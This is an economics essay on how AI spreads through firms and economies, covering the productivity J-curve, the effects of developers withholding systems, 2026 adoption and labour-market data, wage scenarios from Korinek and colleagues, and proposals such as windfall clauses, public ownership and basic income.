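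Computers spread quickly but took a long time to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, traces much of the productivity growth of the 1990s to technology that firms had invested in during the 1970s and 1980s.

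#### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) explains why productivity can appear to fall at first. National statistics count the hours that staff spend reorganising a company, but mostly leave out the value of the better organisation that results.

Take a company of 100 people that produces $20 million worth of services a year, or $200,000 per person. It assigns ten people to reorganise the work around AI for two years, and five for a third year. Everyone else becomes 10% more productive in the second year, 25% in the third and 30% in the fourth. The last column counts the reorganisation as output too, at $200,000 for each person working on it:

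| Year | People reorganising | Measured output | Measured change | Change including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $18.0 million | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | $19.8 million | −1% | +9% |
| 3 | 5 | $23.8 million | +19% | +24% |
| 4 | 0 | $26.0 million | +30% | +30% |

Measured productivity falls and then rises in a J-shaped curve. In the fourth year, the official figure overstates the company's gain in efficiency because the company is using $5 million worth of know-how that the statistics don't count as an asset. If maintaining and financing that know-how costs $1 million a year, the true gain is 25%.

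Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figures once they counted intangible investments related to computing. But weak productivity growth doesn't by itself signal a coming boom, because a technology that didn't work would produce the same early figures.

### Can AI do the work of adoption?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI to follow the older pattern. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which was very important but slow to change the economy. They divide the process into inventing a method, building products with it, early use by individuals, and adaptation by organisations and laws. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting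 large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate their case. It has four main steps:

1. AI changes the economy only when people and organisations use it, not when developers build it or make it available.
2. People take time to learn, and organisations and laws take longer to change.
3. Improving the model does not remove these delays.
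4. So the economic effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly.

As evidence for the first step, they note that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT in 2024, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. For the third step, they argue that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints hold back the rest. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

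The opposing view rejects the third step because an AI agent, unlike an electric motor, might redesign the workplace that uses it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that weaker models would take a lot of tedious work to integrate, whereas a "drop-in remote worker" could join a company much as a new employee does, by reading the documentation, asking colleagues questions and starting work. He expected such workers to arrive before firms had made full use of earlier models, so that the economic effect could come in a jump.

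At the insurance company, an agent could sort the scanned archive, write the software that connects it to the claims system and test its own letters against thousands of old cases. It could not inspect a flooded kitchen or give itself permission to see medical records. The largest uncertainty is whether AI will be allowed to review claims. If the company and its regulator allowed this, all 100 people could work as handlers and settle about 890 claims a week, compared with 613 when people do the reviews. That permission would then help much more than making AI read faster.

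A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, argues that "normal" is the wrong word for AI if it will eventually be able to replace people in much of what they do. The objection is partly about vocabulary, but the third step does weaken as AI becomes able to do more of the work of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement, though they still expect outside constraints to limit its effects.

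### Adoption and productivity in 2026

Estimates of how many businesses or workers use AI range from about 10% to 78%, largely because surveys ask different groups about different stages. All the figures below except the first are for the United States:

| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations worldwide that use AI at all | 2024 | 78% |
| Businesses with a paid AI subscription | January 2026 | 45% |
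| Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms that use AI in any business function, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| The same firms, each counted once | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | about 10% |

The first, second and last figures come from the Council of Economic Advisers. The figure for workers comes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), and the other two come from a Census Bureau survey analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The Census figures are the best guide to the whole economy because the survey covers firms of every size, although only about 10% of the firms asked responded.

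In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the rise from 10% to 18% is not a sudden surge in use. Under the new wording, use barely changed even as the models improved a great deal. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17% and 20% from December to May. By August, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

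Most firms that have adopted AI do not use it intensively. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% use it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that 66% use it only to help people with their tasks. Among firms that have replaced some tasks with AI, 71% have replaced only a small number. Narayanan and Kapoor's account agrees well with the data on how broadly firms use AI.

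A survey that counts the firms using AI will miss a company's shift from drafting emails with AI to handing it whole projects. The Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Anthropic's Claude models, can pick up some of this change. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people writing a blog post or article typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in its chat and office products, but typically gave one instruction in Claude Code, its tool for agents. But these users are far from typical workers. About 30% of respondents to the Index's survey worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees.

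#### What happens in firms that go furthest

Anthropic is the best place to look for AI doing the work of adoption, since its staff have the newest models, know how they work and want them to succeed. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees, tracked over time, also produced more as they took up new tools.

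However, people couldn't keep up with the agents. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that about 80% of delays in agent sessions came from agents waiting for a person, and that the typical employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Staff responded by building tools to monitor the agents, a complementary investment that nobody would have known to make without using the agents. The case therefore supports both sides, since a firm can reorganise within months but human attention still limits what it gains.

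Other companies report a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026) reports that, of the nearly 300 uses covered in the interviews, about 55% had raised output or quality and about 19% had brought no business value yet. In roughly a quarter of those latter cases, checking the AI's work had used up all the time it saved.

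The most common obstacle was having too much AI output to check (49 mentions), followed by resistance from employees (43) and the need for expert review and testing (42). Regulation had only four mentions. This may not count against Narayanan and Kapoor, because firms probably start with uses that the law plainly allows, and regulation may matter more when they try to go further. All of these companies are Anthropic's customers, and the sample would miss companies that gave up on AI.

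#### Productivity and cheap models

US productivity growth has not visibly picked up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. Either slow diffusion or the early part of a J-curve would explain this.

Even a real effect could be hard to see. Suppose AI has raised output by 5% over two years in the firms that use it, and those firms employ 32% of workers. AI would have added about 0.8 percentage points a year to national productivity growth, which is no larger than that growth's ordinary fluctuations.

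Forecasts of how much AI will raise GDP also vary widely. The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates, mostly over about ten years, that range from 0.9% to 45%. All of them assume that AI can only partly replace human labour. For AI that could do every human task, the Council cites a 2001 paper in which Robin Hanson calculated growth of 45% or more every year.

Firms' use of Chinese open-weight models is better evidence for fast diffusion. In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Such firms had already built part of their business around AI, so they could switch models quickly. The chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years, which suggests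 that firms soon make investments specific to one model.

### When access comes late and all at once

So far, access to AI has widened in small steps, a few months apart. If a developer kept its system to itself for a year or two and then released it, everyone else would have to adjust to a much larger advance at once. How far they fall behind in the meantime depends on which complementary investments they can make before they have the system.

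Before a firm has access to advanced AI, it can organise its data, which Dataconomy's *Anthropic Economic Index reveals uneven Claude AI adoption* (2025) describes as a main bottleneck for complex uses such as legal analysis and medical diagnosis. It can also digitise paper records, agree security rules and train staff on weaker models, while governments write laws and utilities build power lines. But nobody can find out where a system makes mistakes without using it, and a firm has to know that before it can decide how much checking to do, redesign jobs or reassure a regulator.

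Suppose a developer finishes an AI system in month 0 and withholds the full version for 18 months. An insurance company needs 12 months to organise its records, then six to test the system on real claims, then nine to reorganise its staff. If weaker versions are available before the full release, suppose that half of what the company learns from testing them also applies to the full system.

| How the system becomes available | What the company has done by month 18 | Higher output begins |
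|---|---|---|
| On sale from the start | Records and testing | Month 27 |
| Weaker versions first, full system in month 18 | Records and half the testing | Month 30 |
| Announced at the start, on sale in month 18 | Records | Month 33 |
| Secret until month 18 | Nothing | Month 45 |

Keeping the system secret for 18 months delays the company by 18 months compared with an immediate sale. If the developer announces the system and describes it well enough for others to prepare, the delay is only six months, and with a staged release it is three. Most of the benefit in this example comes from knowing what is coming. Kokotajlo's proposal to disclose internal capabilities would provide that knowledge without a release.

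The staged release also lets the company earn something from the weaker versions along the way. But if the full system works very differently, the company may have trained people and redesigned jobs for a tool it will soon replace. For example, a firm that spent 2025 teaching its staff to write careful chat prompts might have had to retrain them when agents arrived.

Announcing the new system in advance helps less if the system can do much of the adoption work itself. Suppose it cuts the work on records from 12 months to two, testing from six to three and the reorganisation from nine to six. Testing shrinks less than the work on records because the company has to wait to see whether customers appeal against its decisions. Output would then rise 11 months after release, which is month 29 if the system is kept secret. Announcing it in advance would bring that forward by only two months, instead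 of 12. Early warning therefore helps the economy less if Aschenbrenner is right about drop-in workers than if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Governments might still need the time to prepare for the social effects.

#### Everyone reorganising together

A single large release may also push many firms into the costly part of the J-curve at the same time. Suppose every company in an economy follows the path in the earlier table. They either all start in year 1, or a third of them start in each of the first three years:

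| Year | Measured productivity if all start together | If a third start each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10% | −3% |
| 2 | −1% | −4% |
| 3 | +19% | +3% |
| 4 | +30% | +16% |

If all firms start reorganising at once, the economy gets the gains sooner but first goes through what would look like a severe recession in the statistics. In practice, firms would not all start together, partly because they would be competing for the same scarce engineers and advisers. The shortage would raise costs and spread the reorganisation over a longer period, with the richest firms going first.

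The developer would not have to queue. During the 18 months it would have learned where its system fails and built its own business around it. Costa, Aparício and Aparício (2026) argue in *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* that once AI is widely available, a lasting advantage comes from how well a firm's employees use it, which competitors find hard to copy. The paper doesn't test this theory, but the theory implies that a developer that had kept its AI for itself could keep part of its advantage after everyone else has the same model.

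### Limits that remain after release

A released system can still be too expensive to use. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the price of AI output falls by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the model. AI bills don't necessarily fall that fast, because people find more uses for AI. Anthropic found that conversations about building an app use more than three times as much text as the typical conversation, while a simple explanation uses about a fifth as much. These figures count the text the model reads, writes and reasons through. If the price falls to a ninth and a firm uses 20 times as much, its bill more than doubles.

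Chips may also be scarce. If the chips available for a new system could run two million copies at once, there would be about one copy for every 80 American workers, even if nobody abroad used any. The developer would have to ration access by raising prices, limiting each customer's use or choosing whom to serve. A small firm might have access from the first day but wait a year before it could use the system heavily.

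#### A second Great Divergence?

The differences are largest between countries. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause another "Great Divergence", historians' term for the period when industrialising nations began to grow much faster than the rest of the world. The Council finds the United States ahead on most measures of investment and performance, with about 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI in May 2025. That estimate comes from a dataset covering only 10% to 20% of the global total, so the true share could be quite different.

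Countries outside the United States have a much larger share of AI use than of the computing power that runs it. The United States accounts for 19% of visits to ChatGPT, and middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity. They also have fewer data centres, worse internet connections and less training in digital skills, and AI may work less well in their languages. Free model weights might help with the language problem, since local developers could adapt a model to their own language, but they would not help with the others.

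A delay in diffusion can leave a lasting gap between countries. Suppose two countries both grow at 2% a year until AI raises growth to 4%, in one country immediately and in the other ten years later. By the time the second country speeds up, the first has gained about 21% on it. That percentage gap then stays the same unless the second country grows faster than the first for a while. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in how they adopted technology.

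Poor countries may be able to skip some steps. Many went straight to mobile phones without building landline networks, and the Council of Economic Advisers suggests that smartphones could likewise become their main way to use AI. A phone gives a farmer or a nurse access to a model running abroad, but acting on the model's advice might still require a clinic, road or cold store.

The Council's paper also promotes the Trump administration's policies, including its goal of American dominance in AI, so it barely covers how other countries could catch up. It also deliberately leaves out AI that could do everything people can. If only one country used such AI for the first several years, the ten-year calculation above would greatly understate the gap. If income grew 45% a year in that country and 2% a year in another, income in the first would double relative to the second in about two years.

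## Work, income and ownership after broad access

A country can adopt AI quickly and grow richer while many of its workers earn less. Most people work for a living, so how they fare depends on whether cheap AI makes their labour more valuable or replaces it.

### Complements, substitutes and weak links

AI is a substitute for a worker if it can do the same job, and a complement if it makes the rest of the worker's job more valuable. Suppose an AI system can translate as well as any person for $3 an hour. Customers who care only about the translation won't pay a person more than $3 an hour. But if the law requires courts to use human interpreters, an interpreter who prepares for hearings with the same system may earn more than before.

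Most jobs contain some work of each kind. Suppose that 100 building surveyors each spend ten hours on a report, with eight hours for calculating and writing and two for inspecting the building. Each surveyor finishes four reports a week and sells them for $500 each, earning $2,000. If AI then does the calculating and writing instantly and at no cost, a surveyor can finish 20 reports a week. Output can rise only fivefold, even though AI does 80% of the work, because every report still takes two hours of inspection.

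Competition between surveyors would push the price towards $100, where 20 reports bring in the same $2,000. All 100 surveyors keep their jobs only if customers buy 2,000 reports a week instead of 400. If customers buy 1,000, half of the surveyors have to find other work. Everyone who needs a report gains from the lower price.

If the same thing happened in every industry, the average worker could become up to five times richer. If nothing else were scarce, all the income would go to the people who did the remaining fifth of the work. The limit would be higher if producers could use more AI to make up for scarce human work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, a common assumption in this research, output could rise 25-fold.

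Economists call tasks like the inspection weak links, because they hold back everything that depends on them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of these tasks. The surveyors' arithmetic supports this, since automating 80% of the work allows a fivefold gain, 90% a tenfold gain and 99% a hundredfold gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from automating the last tenth of the work.

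The gains from past automation also came slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At 3 points a year, a machine's advantage over a person doubles in about 23 years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's forecasts that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

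In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects at least 30%, because it expects automation to come much earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. The disagreement is about timing, since the fivefold limit holds only until AI can do the remaining fifth. Historical rates of automation may be a poor guide to a technology that learns many tasks at once.

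### The race between automation and investment

Wages can fall long before AI can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest.

Each rise in the automation threshold makes the economy more productive but crowds people into fewer tasks. Investment helps workers because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Labour stays scarce as long as the ratio of capital to labour is higher than the ratio of automated to human tasks. Once it isn't, some people have to do work that a machine could do, and wages fall to the return on a machine.

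Korinek and Suh's formula and starting values give the following wages, with the starting wage set at 100:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with the original capital | Wage with twice the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

When every task is automated and no capital is added, output is 31% higher than at the start, but wages are 64% lower. The owners of the machines receive both the extra output and the income that workers lose.

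The simulations let automation and capital change together, in four scenarios:

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They rise almost as fast as output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
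| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly and the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

With these parameter values, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. Above 18% a year, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse.

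Korinek and Suh also find that if AI speeds up research, better technology can raise wages again even after machines can do everything. Scarce land or minerals have the opposite effect because they limit how much capital an economy can build up. If such resources earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

People might also reserve some jobs for humans, such as judge and priest, and enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce. A government that wanted the highest possible wages could hold back automation more generally. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would start doing so in year 14, and wages would then keep growing. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually almost all of the economy's potential output would be lost.

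### Why speed matters to displaced workers

Somebody who loses a job at 58 gains little if wages take nine years to recover. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies what governments should do for people during such a transition. Workers in its model live on "islands", each of which represents a kind of job. A new technology arrives that can do the work of some islands, and wages there fall as it gets cheaper. Workers can leave those islands only at a limited rate, as they find openings or learn new skills. Everybody earns more in the end, but people who leave late lose income for years.

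Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to the automation of routine American jobs since 1985. Only about 2.7% of the affected workers moved to other work each year. At that rate, half would still be in routine jobs after 26 years. Their income fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. The best policy in the model taxed the use of the automation technology at 7.5% to 10% for the first decade, then phased the tax out. With that tax, the affected workers did not lose overall.

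Taxing a technology and slowing its development can both keep wages higher, but only the tax raises revenue. Suppose a machine does a job for $20 an hour, so people who do that job can't charge more than $20. A 10% tax raises the price of the machine's work to $22 and lets them earn $22 too. The government collects $2 for every hour the machine works and can give it back to the public. If slower progress had left the machine costing $22 an hour to run, workers would also earn $22, but the extra $2 would pay for resources the machine used up.

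Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit from slower technological progress in their study of routine jobs, even without a tax on adoption. With the best tax, faster progress always helps in their model, because the government can use the tax to slow adoption.

A developer that withholds its AI slows progress for everyone else without raising any public revenue. Announcing the delay would give workers some warning, but at the rate Lehr and Restrepo estimated, only about 4% of them would move to other work in 18 months.

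Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for adopting a new technology slowly because nobody knows at first how much harm it will do. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, so adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the possible harm is proportional to the gain in productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Companies may adopt too quickly because they do not bear all the harm they cause. Applying the same rule to every industry helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises their tentative advice as a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors.

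This argument partly supports safety withholding. Where no government has acted, a developer that keeps a dangerous model off the market may prevent harm that its customers would have ignored. But withholding also makes low-risk users, such as a firm scheduling deliveries, wait as long as a virology laboratory. The argument does not support hoarding, because a hoarder uses its AI as fast as it can and has the usual commercial reasons to ignore harm to others. Both papers therefore support public policy on adoption much more strongly than they support letting a developer decide the pace.

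### The American labour market in 2026

AI has not yet caused high unemployment in the United States. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts the unemployment rate at 4.0%. One month of job losses is weak evidence of a trend. PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026) reports that employers added 165,000 jobs in October and that the government raised its job figures for August and September by a combined 84,000.

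Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a tiny share of the total. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of them from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers normally lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. Companies' explanations are also unreliable, because adopting AI sounds better to investors than weak sales. Other companies may prefer not to mention AI. When Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January during a push into AI, it said it wanted less bureaucracy (Fortune, 2026).

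Layoff counts also leave out people whom companies never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would have been if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average. But companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates later discouraged hiring, so AI may explain only part of the shortfall.

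Evidence about young workers is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. After allowing for firm-wide changes, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The declines were mainly in occupations where AI replaces tasks instead of helping people with them, and they remained when the researchers left out technology firms.

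Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Recent graduates did no worse than before relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

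The two findings are compatible. A young person who can't become a programmer may take a job in a shop instead, so employment in programming can fall without unemployment rising. That person may still earn less for years, and companies that stop training beginners may later run short of experienced staff.

EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks AI's effects on jobs, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. There was also no clear sign that changes in the mix of occupations had followed AI's arrival. However, Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that many other things affect economy-wide figures such as unemployment and benefit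 claims, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a technology that is spreading through many workplaces at once.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market yet. A month earlier Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had argued that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Both could be right, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was talking about the future.

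Employees' share of national income has fallen to a record low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts their pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If that continues, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Pay did not necessarily fall, because total income grew. The labour share also fell during the four decades after 1980, before companies could use AI agents, so this figure alone doesn't measure how much of the latest fall is due to AI.

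### Three scenarios for 2030

Weak effects on the labour market in 2026 could mean that AI will never change it much, or that the large changes have barely begun. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, compares three scenarios whose differences arise almost entirely after 2027. It divides American workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, about 62% of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs, which AI can affect directly. AI affects all other workers, such as builders and electricians, indirectly.

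The table shows the results for the start of 2030. GDP and wages are relative to an economy without AI:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI has affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
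| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI substitutes for many office workers and makes electricians scarcer relative to everything else. Average wages rise, but fewer people have jobs, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Nearly all the increase in GDP goes to owners of capital.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. The United States spends a similar share of GDP on Social Security and Medicare together. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told NPR that growth this fast would bring in so much tax revenue that governments would have options they can't imagine today (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026).

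Compensation may not always be so affordable. In one variant, AI is about as capable as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces more people, they take longer to find new work, and capital remains scarce. Restoring cognitive workers' income would then take 84% of the gain in GDP.

The supply of capital matters as much here as in Korinek and Suh's model. If investors respond weakly to higher returns, the average wage in the extreme scenario falls by 9% instead of rising by 10%. If they supply as much capital as anyone wants at the old return, the wage rises by 30%.

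How quickly wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs. If wages are fully flexible, their pay falls by 42% and few are unemployed. If wages are very rigid, their pay rises by about 3% but 24% have no job.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Their model leaves out advances in robotics, which might soon threaten the electricians' jobs too. It also leaves out any recession that starts because unemployed people spend less. Both omissions could make the extreme scenario look better for workers than it would be.

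### One seller or many

Customers also gain more from cheap AI if several companies sell it. Suppose an AI system can do a month of a small firm's bookkeeping with $10 of computing. Of a million small firms, a quarter would pay up to $400 a month, a quarter up to $300, a quarter up to $200 and a quarter up to $100.

A single seller that has to charge everyone the same price earns most by charging $300. Competition would push the price down towards $10:

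| Who supplies the system | Price per month | Firms that use it | Sellers' monthly profit | Customers' monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sells it | – | None | None | None |
| One seller | $300 | 500,000 | $145 million | $25 million |
| Many sellers | About $10 | 1 million | Almost none | About $240 million |

With one seller, half the firms go without a service they value at far more than it costs, which wastes $70 million a month. If the seller knew what each firm would pay and charged exactly that, every firm would use the system, but the seller would keep the entire $240 million.

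Human bookkeepers have the opposite interest. One who charges $250 a month can compete with a seller who charges $300 but not with one who charges $10. Broad, competitive access therefore helps customers most and puts the most pressure on the people AI replaces. Many people belong to both groups, and they come out ahead only if lower prices save them more than they lose in pay.

Innovators have usually kept little of what their inventions are worth. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2% of the value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell.

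In the substantial scenario, AI would add about $2.5 trillion a year to an economy of $30 trillion. AI developers would together earn $50 billion a year if they kept 2% of that gain, and $500 billion if they kept 20%.

AI developers might keep more than 2% of the value because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and developers can sell access without handing over the model. A developer with a long lead could keep even more by using its AI privately. But as long as rivals are only months behind and open-weight models are cheap, competition will probably stop developers from keeping most of the value.

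Workers might not receive a large share of the gains even if AI developers kept little. Nordhaus measured what innovators kept, whereas the extreme scenario concerns the income of all owners of capital, including those who own chips, data centres and buildings. Competition could eliminate AI companies' profits while the owners of the data centres they rent still made large profits.

### Proposals for sharing the gains

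If one developer earned enormous profits, the public could receive a share through a pledge by the company or a public stake in it. But if competition spread the gains among thousands of firms and property owners, that developer would have little to share, and only broader taxes or ownership would give the public a share of the gains.

In a 2020 report, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. Suppose a developer pledges 20% of any profit above 1% of world output, a threshold of about $1.2 trillion today. If it earned $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $160 billion, or about $20 for every person on Earth. Making the promise costs a company little today because it will probably never have to pay.

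However, a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to break its promise. A company that keeps its AI for itself could also avoid reporting a profit by spending everything it earns on more computing power. OpenAI made a similar commitment when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with a stake of about 26% for the nonprofit.

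*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes sharing the gains by letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the leading AI companies. In one version, a single publicly traded American company develops AGI under US regulation. Rival powers can also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% each, which gives them a reason to protect the company rather than attack it. The host government promises not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes on it.

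Bostrom compares this plan with a project owned by the US government, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Even if all Americans, about 4.2% of the world's population, shared equally in a national project, the coefficient would be about 0.96 because everyone else would get nothing. He estimates that the coefficient for world stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92.

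Both figures are close to complete inequality, which is the plan's main weakness. People without savings can't buy shares, and those who live from one pay cheque to the next may need the money most. Bostrom replies that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares on their behalf, and that states could still tax dividends and capital gains. But a promise of no special taxes could prevent a government from taxing an unexpectedly large fortune.

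Wider ownership has advanced further than the windfall clause. Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026 let ordinary investors buy its shares, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. A US law of July 2025 also provides $1,000 in a stock market account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028, though this is too little and comes too late to help anyone who loses a job this decade.

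Governments could instead tax capital in general, or just computing power. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer find that if workers could vote on how to manage automation, a majority would in the long run tax capital more heavily than labour and use the money for a partial basic income.

A tax on computing could discourage the investment that keeps wages up. In Korinek and Suh's model, when machines can do 80% of tasks, doubling capital raises the wage from 44 to 119. The tax would also fall as heavily on AI that helps nurses as on AI that replaces clerks, and companies could avoid it by moving their data centres abroad.

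The objection that taxing capital lowers wages no longer applies once machines can do everything, because more capital then no longer raises wages. A government might therefore do well to keep the tax low at first and raise it as automation nears completion. The United States has so far moved toward lower taxes on capital, with a July 2025 law that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including AI chips, in the year they buy it.

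Cash payments would reach people who own nothing. Giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of the economy. That is close to the 9% of GDP that Korinek and colleagues calculate for the extreme scenario, in which the country would be a third richer. The payments would be much harder to afford in today's economy.

Paying only the people who lose their jobs would cost less, but governments find it hard to identify them. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that America's programme for workers displaced by trade paid out less than one additional cent for each dollar of income lost to import competition.

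The most serious objection to living on government cash payments is political, because recipients can defend their income only by voting, while workers can strike or find another employer. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser whom Irwin and Brown quote, would rather use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, because a tight labour market gives workers choices. His plan works only while people can do these jobs well enough that the public still wants them to.

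Company proposals on cash payments have become more detailed. Gizmodo's *What happens if AI causes 25% unemployment* describes Anthropic's June 2026 plan. At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would prioritise larger unemployment benefits, with extra help for the hardest-hit sectors. If AI became a general substitute for human labour, Anthropic would consider encouraging firms to replace people gradually. For the worst case, it suggests new taxes, basic income, public investment funds and shared ownership.

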